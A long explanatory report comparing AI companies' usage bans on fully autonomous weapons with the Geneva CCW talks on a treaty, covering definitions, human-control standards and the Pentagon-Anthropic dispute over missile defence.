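# Company bans and state treaties as limits on lethal autonomous weapons

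## Autonomous weapons and the two ways of limiting them

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have long had such weapons. Mines are the crudest example, and many warships carry radar-guided guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves.

Some AI companies forbid customers to use their models in fully autonomous lethal weapons. States have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Company bans bind customers, while a treaty would bind the states that join it, but anyone drafting either has to draw a line somewhere in the same short sequence of events, from a sensor reading to an explosion.

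### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars somewhere in a valley. His staff have a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles an area until it strikes something or runs out of fuel. Before launch, they enter the area, how long the munition may stay there, and a target profile, which is a general description of what it should hit. A profile may consist of a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed or a direction of travel. In this case it consists of the radar emission and the outline of one type of vehicle.

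The sensors first *find* an emission from the valley floor. To *identify* its source, the software computes how closely the reading matches the profile. Three vehicles match, so the software has to *select* one, perhaps the nearest. The munition then *engages* by diving and exploding. Finally, someone has to *assess* whether the radar still works, whether the blast hit anybody else and whether a second munition should follow. Since the first munition no longer exists, the evidence has to come from another drone or from soldiers nearby.

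Nobody on the staff knew at launch which vehicle would blow up, or when. Neil Davison advises the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he defines these weapons by this lack of knowledge, saying that the person who activates one does not know who or what it will strike, or exactly where or when.

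Most definitions of autonomous weapons share the verbs "select" and "engage", but states have disagreed over whether to add "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin on the Geneva talks, quotes a draft with only the first two verbs, while the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a later draft from the same talks, has all three. Each added verb narrows the class of weapons covered, because a weapon must then perform one more function by itself before the rule applies.

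A person can be involved at several points in this chain. The usual labels come from debates about US policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) ties them to the definitions in the Pentagon's directive. If the munition strikes only a vehicle that an operator has picked, the operator is "in the loop" and the weapon is semi-autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile is also semi-autonomous, because it guides itself to a target that a human identified. If the munition picks its own vehicle while an operator watches and can call off the attack, the operator is "on the loop". If it picks its own vehicle and the operator can't call off the attack, because the munition has no communications link or the enemy has jammed it, the operator is "out of the loop".

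An autonomous weapon is still autonomous when an operator is "on the loop", supervising it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, includes a category of "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which select and engage targets without waiting for anyone. But the Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" as a synonym for "out of the loop". A company that forbids "fully autonomous" use without defining the phrase therefore does not make clear whether the ban covers supervised weapons. The same weapon may also move between labels, since the directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

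The line between in-the-loop and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a person choosing the target. If staff have seen a particular column of vehicles and send the munition against it, they have chosen the targets, even if the munition selects which vehicle in the column to hit. If they specify only a type of vehicle, the software chooses the target. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states hold the Geneva discussions, stated this understanding on the record in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

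People also make decisions before a weapon is launched, and US policy gives those decisions considerable weight. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a human who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon may have exercised the judgment the policy requires, even though the weapon then operates autonomously. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) likewise rejects the idea that such a weapon makes a "decision", and attributes the decision to attack to a human in every case. Whether a decision at launch gives humans enough control is a separate and harder question.

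### Weapon, decision-support system, language model

In a different case, software sifts drone video and intercepted signals and gives the staff a ranked list of probable radars, and an officer orders a pilot to bomb the first entry. The software has found and identified the target and done much of the selecting, but it is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon because a person ordered the attack. The ICRC leaves such systems out of its analysis of autonomous weapons, and a treaty limit on autonomous weapons would not by itself cover them. The distinction is clear in principle but less clear in a headquarters where an officer approves forty entries in ten minutes.

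A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text, and often images, and produces text or instructions for other software. In its account of the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the applications of such models. In the valley, a model might summarise the intercepts that feed the ranked list. With the right connecting software, it might also translate a commander's order into a search area and a target profile for the munition. The same model, under the same licence, can thus provide input to both a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon, though it is itself neither.

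The draft characterization in the GGE's rolling text of December 2025 covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, so the test applies to the assembled system. States own that system and can see what it contains, whereas an AI company sells one component and may never learn what its customer has connected to it.

A weapon can be autonomous without using AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, though a mine may contain only a simple trigger such as a pressure plate. Conversely, under the ICRC's definition, a drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person defined beforehand. Rules about AI in weapons and rules about autonomous weapons therefore overlap, but each covers cases the other does not.

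### The law that already binds every attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules govern every attack:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if they should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
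- **Precautions.** They must do what is feasible to spare civilians: verify the target, choose weapons and timing with care, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

In the valley, distinction depends on how well the target profile separates an air-defence radar from anything else that looks like one or emits similar signals. Proportionality is harder to assess, because a radar alone on a hillside and the same radar beside a clinic call for different judgments. The commander does not know which situation will arise, so he has to make one judgment that holds for the whole area and the whole time the munition may circle. A smaller area and a shorter flight make that judgment easier to defend. An operator with a working link can still take precautions during the flight, such as calling off the attack when a bus appears, but without a link all precautions have to be taken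 before launch.

The ICRC argues that software can perform technical tasks, but that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain answerable for the result.

Current practice limits many of these difficulties. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons do not move, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the major exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable. It also warns that current trends, including swarming, greater autonomy and a wider range of targets, risk weakening the existing restraints.

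For that reason the ICRC wants more than a restatement of the three rules. In a working paper for the GGE's session of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, and to confine the rest to objects that are military by nature. Russia's delegate told the other parties that September that humanitarian law applies in full and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. All three accept that the law applies but disagree about whether it is enough. The disagreement is partly empirical, because it concerns how these weapons will perform in places more crowded than the open sea.

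### A supplier's rule and a state's promise

A company limit is a supplier's rule on what customers may do with its product. It usually starts in a usage policy, the published terms that list the forbidden uses of a company's AI. For example, Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using its models to incite violence, according to the Congressional Research Service. A large customer such as a defence ministry may negotiate its own contract, which can repeat, loosen or replace the policy.

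A company can back its written restrictions with technical controls. It can train its model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and cut off a customer's access to its servers. It has less control when the model runs inside the customer's own closed network, and very little over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer.

A treaty limit is a rule that states accept as binding on themselves under international law. Governments are careful about giving that consent. Before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, Turkey's delegation stated for the record that it understood the text not to create new legal obligations for states in itself, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. But once a state has consented, the rule reaches further than any contract, because the state can pass laws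 that bind its army and every supplier on its territory.

| | Company limit | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The supplier, or supplier and customer together in a contract | States, in negotiation |
| Whom it binds | The customer that accepts the terms | The states that consent |
| How it changes | The supplier revises its policy, or both sides amend the contract | The parties agree on an amendment or a new protocol |
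| What follows a breach | The supplier can suspend access, end the contract or sue | Other states can protest and invoke the state's responsibility |

The obvious attraction of a company ban is speed. A supplier can write a usage policy in an afternoon, but it can delete the policy just as quickly. The policy also binds only that supplier, and a competitor may offer the same government a model on other terms. The Anthropic dispute has brought to court the question of whether a government has to accept such a rule at all.

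Governments can also restrain themselves without a treaty. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department can rewrite the directive on its own, though Congress requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. An update was already pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared.

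### How the CCW makes rules

States discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. It is a framework convention, with general provisions on matters such as joining, amending and leaving in the main text and rules on particular weapons in protocols. A state must accept at least two protocols to become a party and may decline the others. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally become the sixth. The convention provides no inspectors or court, which leaves compliance largely to the parties.

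The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favour treaty negotiations. Of these, 70 are parties to the CCW, which is a majority of the parties but not enough under the consensus rule. Later that year Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The case for consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced arsenals in the talks, and a protocol they had accepted would constrain the weapons that matter most, although the rule also lets those countries block any such protocol.

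A proposal must pass several stages, starting with the parties giving a group of experts a mandate. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so no delegation had to concede that the instrument would be binding.

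The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a rolling text, the successive drafts of the elements by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He later described this work to the parties at a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch reports that the session ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair had proposed stopping the clock on the evening of the 4th.

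The experts can only make recommendations to the parties, which make decisions mainly at the review conference they hold every five years. The November 2026 conference extended the experts' work through 2028 but did not open negotiations on a treaty, the Turkish news channel Anews reported. Even if negotiations had opened, the parties would still have had to agree on a protocol, and each state would then have had to decide whether to accept it.

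A company writing a limit into a contract and states negotiating a protocol face much the same tasks in much the same order. They have to define the weapons they mean and specify the human control they require. The company then needs agreement from a single military customer, while the states need it from well over a hundred governments. Both also need a plan for when a government rejects the limit. After that, someone has to check compliance and estimate what the limit changes if a rival supplier is willing to sell or if the largest military powers stay outside, as they have with the treaties banning mines and cluster munitions. How each approach handles these tasks bears on who should set the limit.

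## Defining which weapons are covered

Companies and states describe autonomous weapons in similar terms, but their definitions differ in which real weapons they cover, mostly because of small words such as "fully", "capable" and "or". A drafter who copies one of these definitions is therefore also choosing which existing weapons to restrict.

### The current wordings

Company policies mostly restrict weapons in general. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers from using its models to produce, modify or design weapons or other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. The licence terms for Meta's Llama models prohibit military and warfare uses, although Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors in November 2024. xAI's acceptable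 use policy of January 2025 is narrower and names biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons. Google promised in 2018 not to pursue weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, but withdrew the promise in February 2025.

Taken literally, a rule against designing weapons covers rifle sights as well as drone swarms. A company that wants military customers has to loosen such a rule for them, and the remaining restrictions refer to autonomy. Anthropic kept two bans in its dealings with the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. In a statement of 26 February 2026 explaining the second ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets.

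OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has a different clause, which the company published when it announced the agreement. The department may not use OpenAI's system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On its face, the clause adds a contractual ban only where the government already has a rule requiring human control. The Pentagon's directive requires only human *judgment*, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon.

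The American directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the specific group of targets it is sent against. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or mines, which are the most common autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in March 2026, gives January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision.

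The GGE adopted its own description on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. Under this description, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, while no human operator intervenes. The chair called this a working characterization, and the paragraph allows states to change it later. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves key questions open.

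The ICRC accepts that description and wants stronger rules. Under its two-tier proposal, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the development and use of all the others. The ICRC restated this proposal after the November review conference, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

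### What each drafting choice costs

A ban on "fully" autonomous weapons is easier to accept because it exempts supervised weapons. It is also easier to evade, because having one officer with a stop button watch forty drones may be enough to exempt them. Dropping "fully" extends the ban to supervised weapons that navies have used for decades, and a carelessly worded definition can cover far more. The general definition in S.4697, a U.S. Senate bill, covers weapons able to "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, while the directive and the GGE both join their verbs with "and". Taken alone, the bill's "or" would count any missile that homes in by itself on a target its pilot has chosen as an autonomous weapon.

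The word "capable" matters just as much. According to the United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair recorded before the group adopted paragraph 25 that the word applies to everything after it. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design. An army therefore can't take a weapon outside the description by keeping it in manual mode or by citing a brochure that describes it as a surveillance drone. The drawback is that the description also covers weapons whose owners never intend to use the autonomous mode, and a software update can bring a weapon under it.

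Capability is harder to define when the weapon is a network. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" for components that, on Sari's reading in EJIL: Talk!, the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording is "operating together", which the chair maintained means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a network one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, and nobody can list in advance which components will operate together. Read literally, the new wording could make ordinary sensors and data-processing software parts of a weapon. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, might then have to review them as weapons under its Article 36.

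The difference matters in practice for an AI company. If an army can replace a language model with simpler software without grounding its drones, the model was arguably not "functionally integrated" with them, though it does operate together with them.

The requirement of loss of life was added late. In the December 2025 rolling text, the GGE on LAWS left lethal effects out of the main sentence and added that a system still fits the description if it could also be used merely to injure people or destroy objects. The adopted version puts loss of life into the main sentence. Because "capable" also applies to that phrase, nearly every autonomous weapon with an explosive charge remains covered, whatever its target. Weapons that can't kill, such as a jammer or a drone that throws a net, are no longer covered. A state worried about autonomous attacks on power stations would prefer "force" to "lethal",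 although the wider word would also cover many defensive devices that nobody objects to.

States disagree more sharply about the choice between people and objects as targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposed ban also covers weapons whose target profile represents people in any other way. Because the test is what triggers the weapon, a munition that recognises tanks falls outside the ban even if it kills the crew inside, while a gun that recognises soldiers is covered even if it only ever fires at soldiers.

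The ICRC gives three reasons for drawing the line there:

- Sensors would have to tell a fighter from a civilian, and also from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which they would do so without a significant risk of unlawful killing.
- Governments that owned such weapons might turn them on their own populations in policing, where human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort.
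- Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them.

This rule would disadvantage an army that expects infantry assaults, because the army would have to give up guns that automatically fire on approaching soldiers.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack an object only if it is military by nature, such as a tank, missile or warship. International humanitarian law also allows attacks on civilian objects while they serve a military purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A person watching the bus may notice the change, but a munition with "bus" in its target profile will not detect it. Earlier drafts contained a restriction of this kind, and its removal is one of the ICRC's main complaints about the text.

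States also narrowed the text from development to use. The December 2025 draft still included a paragraph calling on them to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair deleted it on 3 September 2026, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia asked for some mention of transfers and diversion. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development. If the elements became a treaty unchanged, a state could build and export a weapon that the treaty forbids anyone to use.

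A supplier, by contrast, may help develop a weapon and see nothing of its use, so a ban on design suits it better than a ban on use. Yet Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban on designing weapons. A company that wants evidence of reliability before it lifts a limit has to let somebody build and test the weapon.

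### Reliability and ethical grounds

Amodei justified the ban by saying that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence but need guardrails that don't yet exist, and he did not call them wrong in themselves. Anthropic's limit therefore lasts until the technology and its safeguards improve, but his statement includes no error rate or test for lifting it.

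The share of an autonomous weapon's strikes that hit the wrong target depends on where it is used as well as on its software's error rate. Suppose a munition's software recognises every enemy radar vehicle, but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a radar. In a district with 10 radars and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would find 12 matches on average, 2 of them civilian, so one strike in six would hit the wrong vehicle. In a sparsely populated valley with 10 radars and 100 civilian vehicles, only about 1 in 100 matches would be wrong. A clause that permits autonomous weapons once they are "reliable" therefore has to specify the place, the target, the tolerable error and who decides whether the weapon has passed.

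The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and new tests whenever the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. Senior officials then approve the weapon. On paper, Amodei and the Pentagon agree that an autonomous weapon should work before anyone fields it, but they disagree about whether a supplier may withhold its own component because it doubts that the weapon works.

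A ban based on ethics would still apply when weapons perform better in tests. The ICRC has urged states for years to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", as the Associated Press reports in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On this view, a sensor match, however accurate, is the wrong kind of reason to kill somebody, because no person has considered the victim and taken responsibility for the death. But weapons have long killed people whom nobody saw, and a gunner who shells a map square does not consider any particular person either. Defenders of the ethical view can reply that the gunner at least chose where and when to fire.

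The most serious objection to an absolute rule is that it could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia's delegate, like the US government, argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. If a future weapon hit fewer bystanders than a frightened young soldier does, a permanent ban would forbid the safer option. Nobody has yet shown that such a weapon exists for crowded places, so the objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a ban today.

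The ICRC's practical reasons fall between these grounds, and one of them gets stronger as the technology improves. A gun that reliably recognises people would be more useful to a government clearing a square of protesters. People who share that worry therefore have reason to reject a limit that ends once the weapons become reliable.

The GGE's adopted text relies on neither ground. Human Rights Watch notes that the group cut the reference to ethical considerations and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". The group also narrowed the frame from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. According to the chair's account in the United Nations transcript, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

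### Six systems under four definitions

The results in the table depend on the following assumptions. A sailor watches the ship's gun and can stop it. The loitering munition searches for and attacks one type of military radar, and has no link to an operator after launch. The drone has no mode in which it picks its own target. The language model assigns targets to the swarm, and nobody approves them. An officer orders every attack that the ranking software suggests. The interceptor battery fires too quickly for anyone to step in, and it can hit only incoming missiles. The last column is for cases where Anthropic's model does the selecting or ranking, since otherwise the company has nothing to withhold.

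| System | US directive | GGE elements | ICRC proposal | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Inside | Restricted | Probably outside |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Autonomous | Inside | Restricted | Inside |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Swarm directed by a language model | Autonomous | Inside | Prohibited if it targets people or is unpredictable, otherwise restricted | Inside |
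| Target-ranking software with human approval | Outside | Outside by itself | Outside | Outside |
| Automated missile-defence interceptor | Autonomous | Arguable | Restricted | Inside as worded, though Anthropic says it permits the use |

The consequences of "Inside" differ by column. Under the directive, it usually means extra review by senior officials. Under the GGE elements, a set of non-binding formulations applies. Under Anthropic's limit, the customer may not use the model.

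The definitions differ on the ship's gun because a sailor can stop it. The gun meets the GGE's test of capability because it can complete an engagement without him and could hit a crewed aircraft as well as a missile. Amodei's phrase requires that humans be out of the loop entirely, so it doesn't cover the gun, which still has the sailor on the loop. The directive counts the gun as autonomous but exempts it from senior review, along with other supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The ICRC would allow the gun to keep firing at missiles but forbid a mode that fires at swimmers.

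All four definitions cover the loitering munition. The ICRC would still permit it, with limits on where and for how long it operates, because its targets, military radars, are military objectives by nature. The ICRC's restriction would rule out a target profile widened to any vehicle with a large antenna, because the munition might then strike a television van.

The drone is the easiest case to classify. An operator has chosen the target, so no definition treats the weapon as autonomous, and Amodei has called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The drone's classification is also the easiest to change. If the manufacturer adds a mode in which the drone hunts for its own targets, the GGE's definition covers it even when an operator picks every target, because that definition depends on what the weapon is "capable" of doing. Anthropic's limit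 concerns what the customer does with the model, so it would apply only when the customer switches that mode on.

The directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in a working paper on target selection, so the language model can't be the swarm's operator, and its choice of targets can't make the drones semi-autonomous weapons. The ICRC's answer depends on what the drones target and how well their commander can predict the model. Language models can respond differently to small changes in their input, so a commander would struggle to show that he could anticipate the effects of a swarm directed by one.

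None of the four definitions covers the ranking software by itself. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reached the same conclusion about the GGE's earlier rolling text, although they note that some people want decision-support systems on the agenda because such systems raise similar concerns. Under Sari's literal reading of "operating together", the software would be covered as part of a combination if the army also connected it to a munition that can act on its list without approval. This would be true even if an officer continued to approve each strike, as happens today, because the test is what the combination can do.

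The interceptor shows a weakness in using "lethal" to define which weapons are covered. The GGE's description may not cover a battery that can hit only ballistic missiles, because no one rides on them and the battery arguably can't engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The December draft would have covered it, since its main sentence had no such requirement. Both versions cover a battery that can also shoot down a crewed bomber. The directive has no test of lethality. The ICRC would restrict the interceptor only lightly, because the missiles it targets are military by nature and hard to mistake for civilian vehicles.

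### The missile-defence objection

This last case became part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026 the Washington Post reported a defence official's account of a meeting between the two sides. According to the official, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States, and Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

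The government's complaint doesn't depend on which of the two conflicting accounts of the conversation is correct. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and many missiles take far less. A commander needs to know beforehand what he may use, because there is no time to ask a supplier how it interprets its contract. Under Amodei's definition, a battery that selects and engages missiles with no human in the loop is a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could reasonably worry about relying on a supplier's assurance that it may use such a battery when the wording of the limit forbids it.

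Anthropic's answer is also reasonable, though limited. The company says it allowed the use, and its concern about unreliable targeting is weakest when the target is a warhead in the upper atmosphere. A language model would also be more likely to help people sort warnings or allocate interceptors than to steer an interceptor. People would still make the decision in that role, so the limit would not apply.

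Both sides could have removed the doubt with a written exception for weapons that engage only incoming missiles and uncrewed aircraft. The Pentagon can draft such an exception, since its directive already has one for the defence of ships and bases that applies only to targets that are objects. Crewed bombers carrying missiles and launchers that have not yet fired are harder to write rules for, because attacking them in the name of missile defence kills people.

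## Setting the human control that is required

A commander can use a definition to work out whether a rule covers his munition, but not what he has to know before he launches it or whether he must be able to call it back. Campaigners, the Pentagon and the Geneva experts have each offered a phrase to settle those questions. The phrases sound alike, but a commander could satisfy one while failing another.

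### Three standards

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. In a memorandum for delegates that November, it applied the phrase to individual attacks and set three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been proposed as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who weighed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the result. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where an operator just presses a button whenever a light comes on.

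The Pentagon's directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The directive's design rules are more concrete. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intends, and if it can't, it must end them or seek further input from an operator. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 and that the Pentagon had not released one by late September.

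The Geneva experts joined the two nouns. In the December 2025 rolling text, the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
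- The system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

A commander who uses the loitering munition with no link to its operator meets the American standard if he chose the area and target profile with care and the weapon went through the required reviews and tests. He can probably meet the December measures too, because their "and/or" wording allows a self-destruct timer in place of a recall button. Under Article 36's standard, he has to show that he understood this particular attack. That is plausible if the weapon flies over a bare hillside for half an hour, but hard to believe if it flies over a whole district for an afternoon.

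By September 2026 delegates were arguing over the chair's proposal to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase "strongly invites" a reading in which people control the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Pakistan objected that if "human" is attached only to "judgment", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the change and considered the old phrase a major concession already. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" linked to both nouns. The chair's wording remained in the adopted elements.

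Company limits are less specific about the quality of human control. Amodei's phrase about taking humans out of the loop does not specify how closely a person who stays in the loop must pay attention, and OpenAI's clause relies on whatever standard the government has set. Neither company has published a minimum for the information or time that person must have.

### Reasons and understanding

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person controls an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful control.

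The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. One can test this by changing a fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. If a school bus stopped beside the radar, the commander would have a strong reason not to strike. A munition that would dive anyway does not track that reason, however accurately it recognises radars. The commander can fix this by adding a sensor that detects buses, keeping an operator on the link, or choosing a valley with no road.

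The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. An officer who approves a target list without knowing how the software ranks its entries doesn't meet this condition, and neither does an engineer who understands the ranking but doesn't know that anyone will use it to choose bombing targets.

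On this account, being near the trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. This answers the complaint that human control just means slower weapons. It also makes limits harder to draft, because people have conflicting reasons. A munition that aborts whenever civilians appear responds to the humanitarian reason to spare them, but not to the commander's reason to destroy the radar before his own aircraft arrive. The theory doesn't rank those reasons. The law of armed conflict partly does, through proportionality, but someone still has to apply it.

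### Before launch or during the attack

The ICRC requires the user to make that judgment before activating an autonomous weapon. It treats activation by a person as the start of the attack, and the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and period of the attack.

Aurel Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that this can't work. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one classified, which he calls individuation. Before launch, a commander can establish that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the object a sensor will detect an hour later is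 a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signals and dives on a match. People built the library and set the confidence required for a match, but the weapon confirms the individual target. He argues that if the law reserved every legal determination to humans, no weapon of this kind could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself rejects.

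Sari describes three designs for handling the judgments that remain after launch. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgment itself, but current technology can't assess proportionality. Or it can break off whenever it meets a situation it can't assess, and so lose many legitimate targets. The third design is the most practical for a munition over a valley. All three depend on the operator knowing in advance how the weapon will behave, so Sari accepts delegation only if the weapon's functions are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The GGE cut those four requirements ten days after he published.

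Delegates had the same argument about capacity. Ireland had proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air defences face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anybody to intervene. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that someone be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one. Pakistan identified the difference between the two sides. If giving effect to a judgment means only acting with care, a diligent commander has done his duty "whatever the system was capable of". Capacity is instead a property of the weapon, which an engineer can test.

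### Conditions that a commander can fail

A requirement for "appropriate" or "meaningful" human control is hard to breach because nobody can say exactly what falls short of it. A drafter can replace these words with conditions that are clearly either met or not met. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Condition | Wording nobody can fail | Wording somebody can fail |
|---|---|---|
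| Knowledge of the target | The commander has adequate information | The commander has seen the target profile, its error rate in similar terrain and a list of civilian objects that resemble the target |
| Area and duration | Use is suitably limited | The weapon stays inside marked coordinates and ends its search after 40 minutes |
| Time to decide | A human reviews targets | One reviewer has at least ten minutes and the original imagery for each target |
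| Power to abort | Humans remain in control | An operator can stop the attack until five seconds before impact, and the weapon disarms itself if it loses the link |
| Responsible person | Accountability is ensured | The order names the officer who approved the profile and limits |

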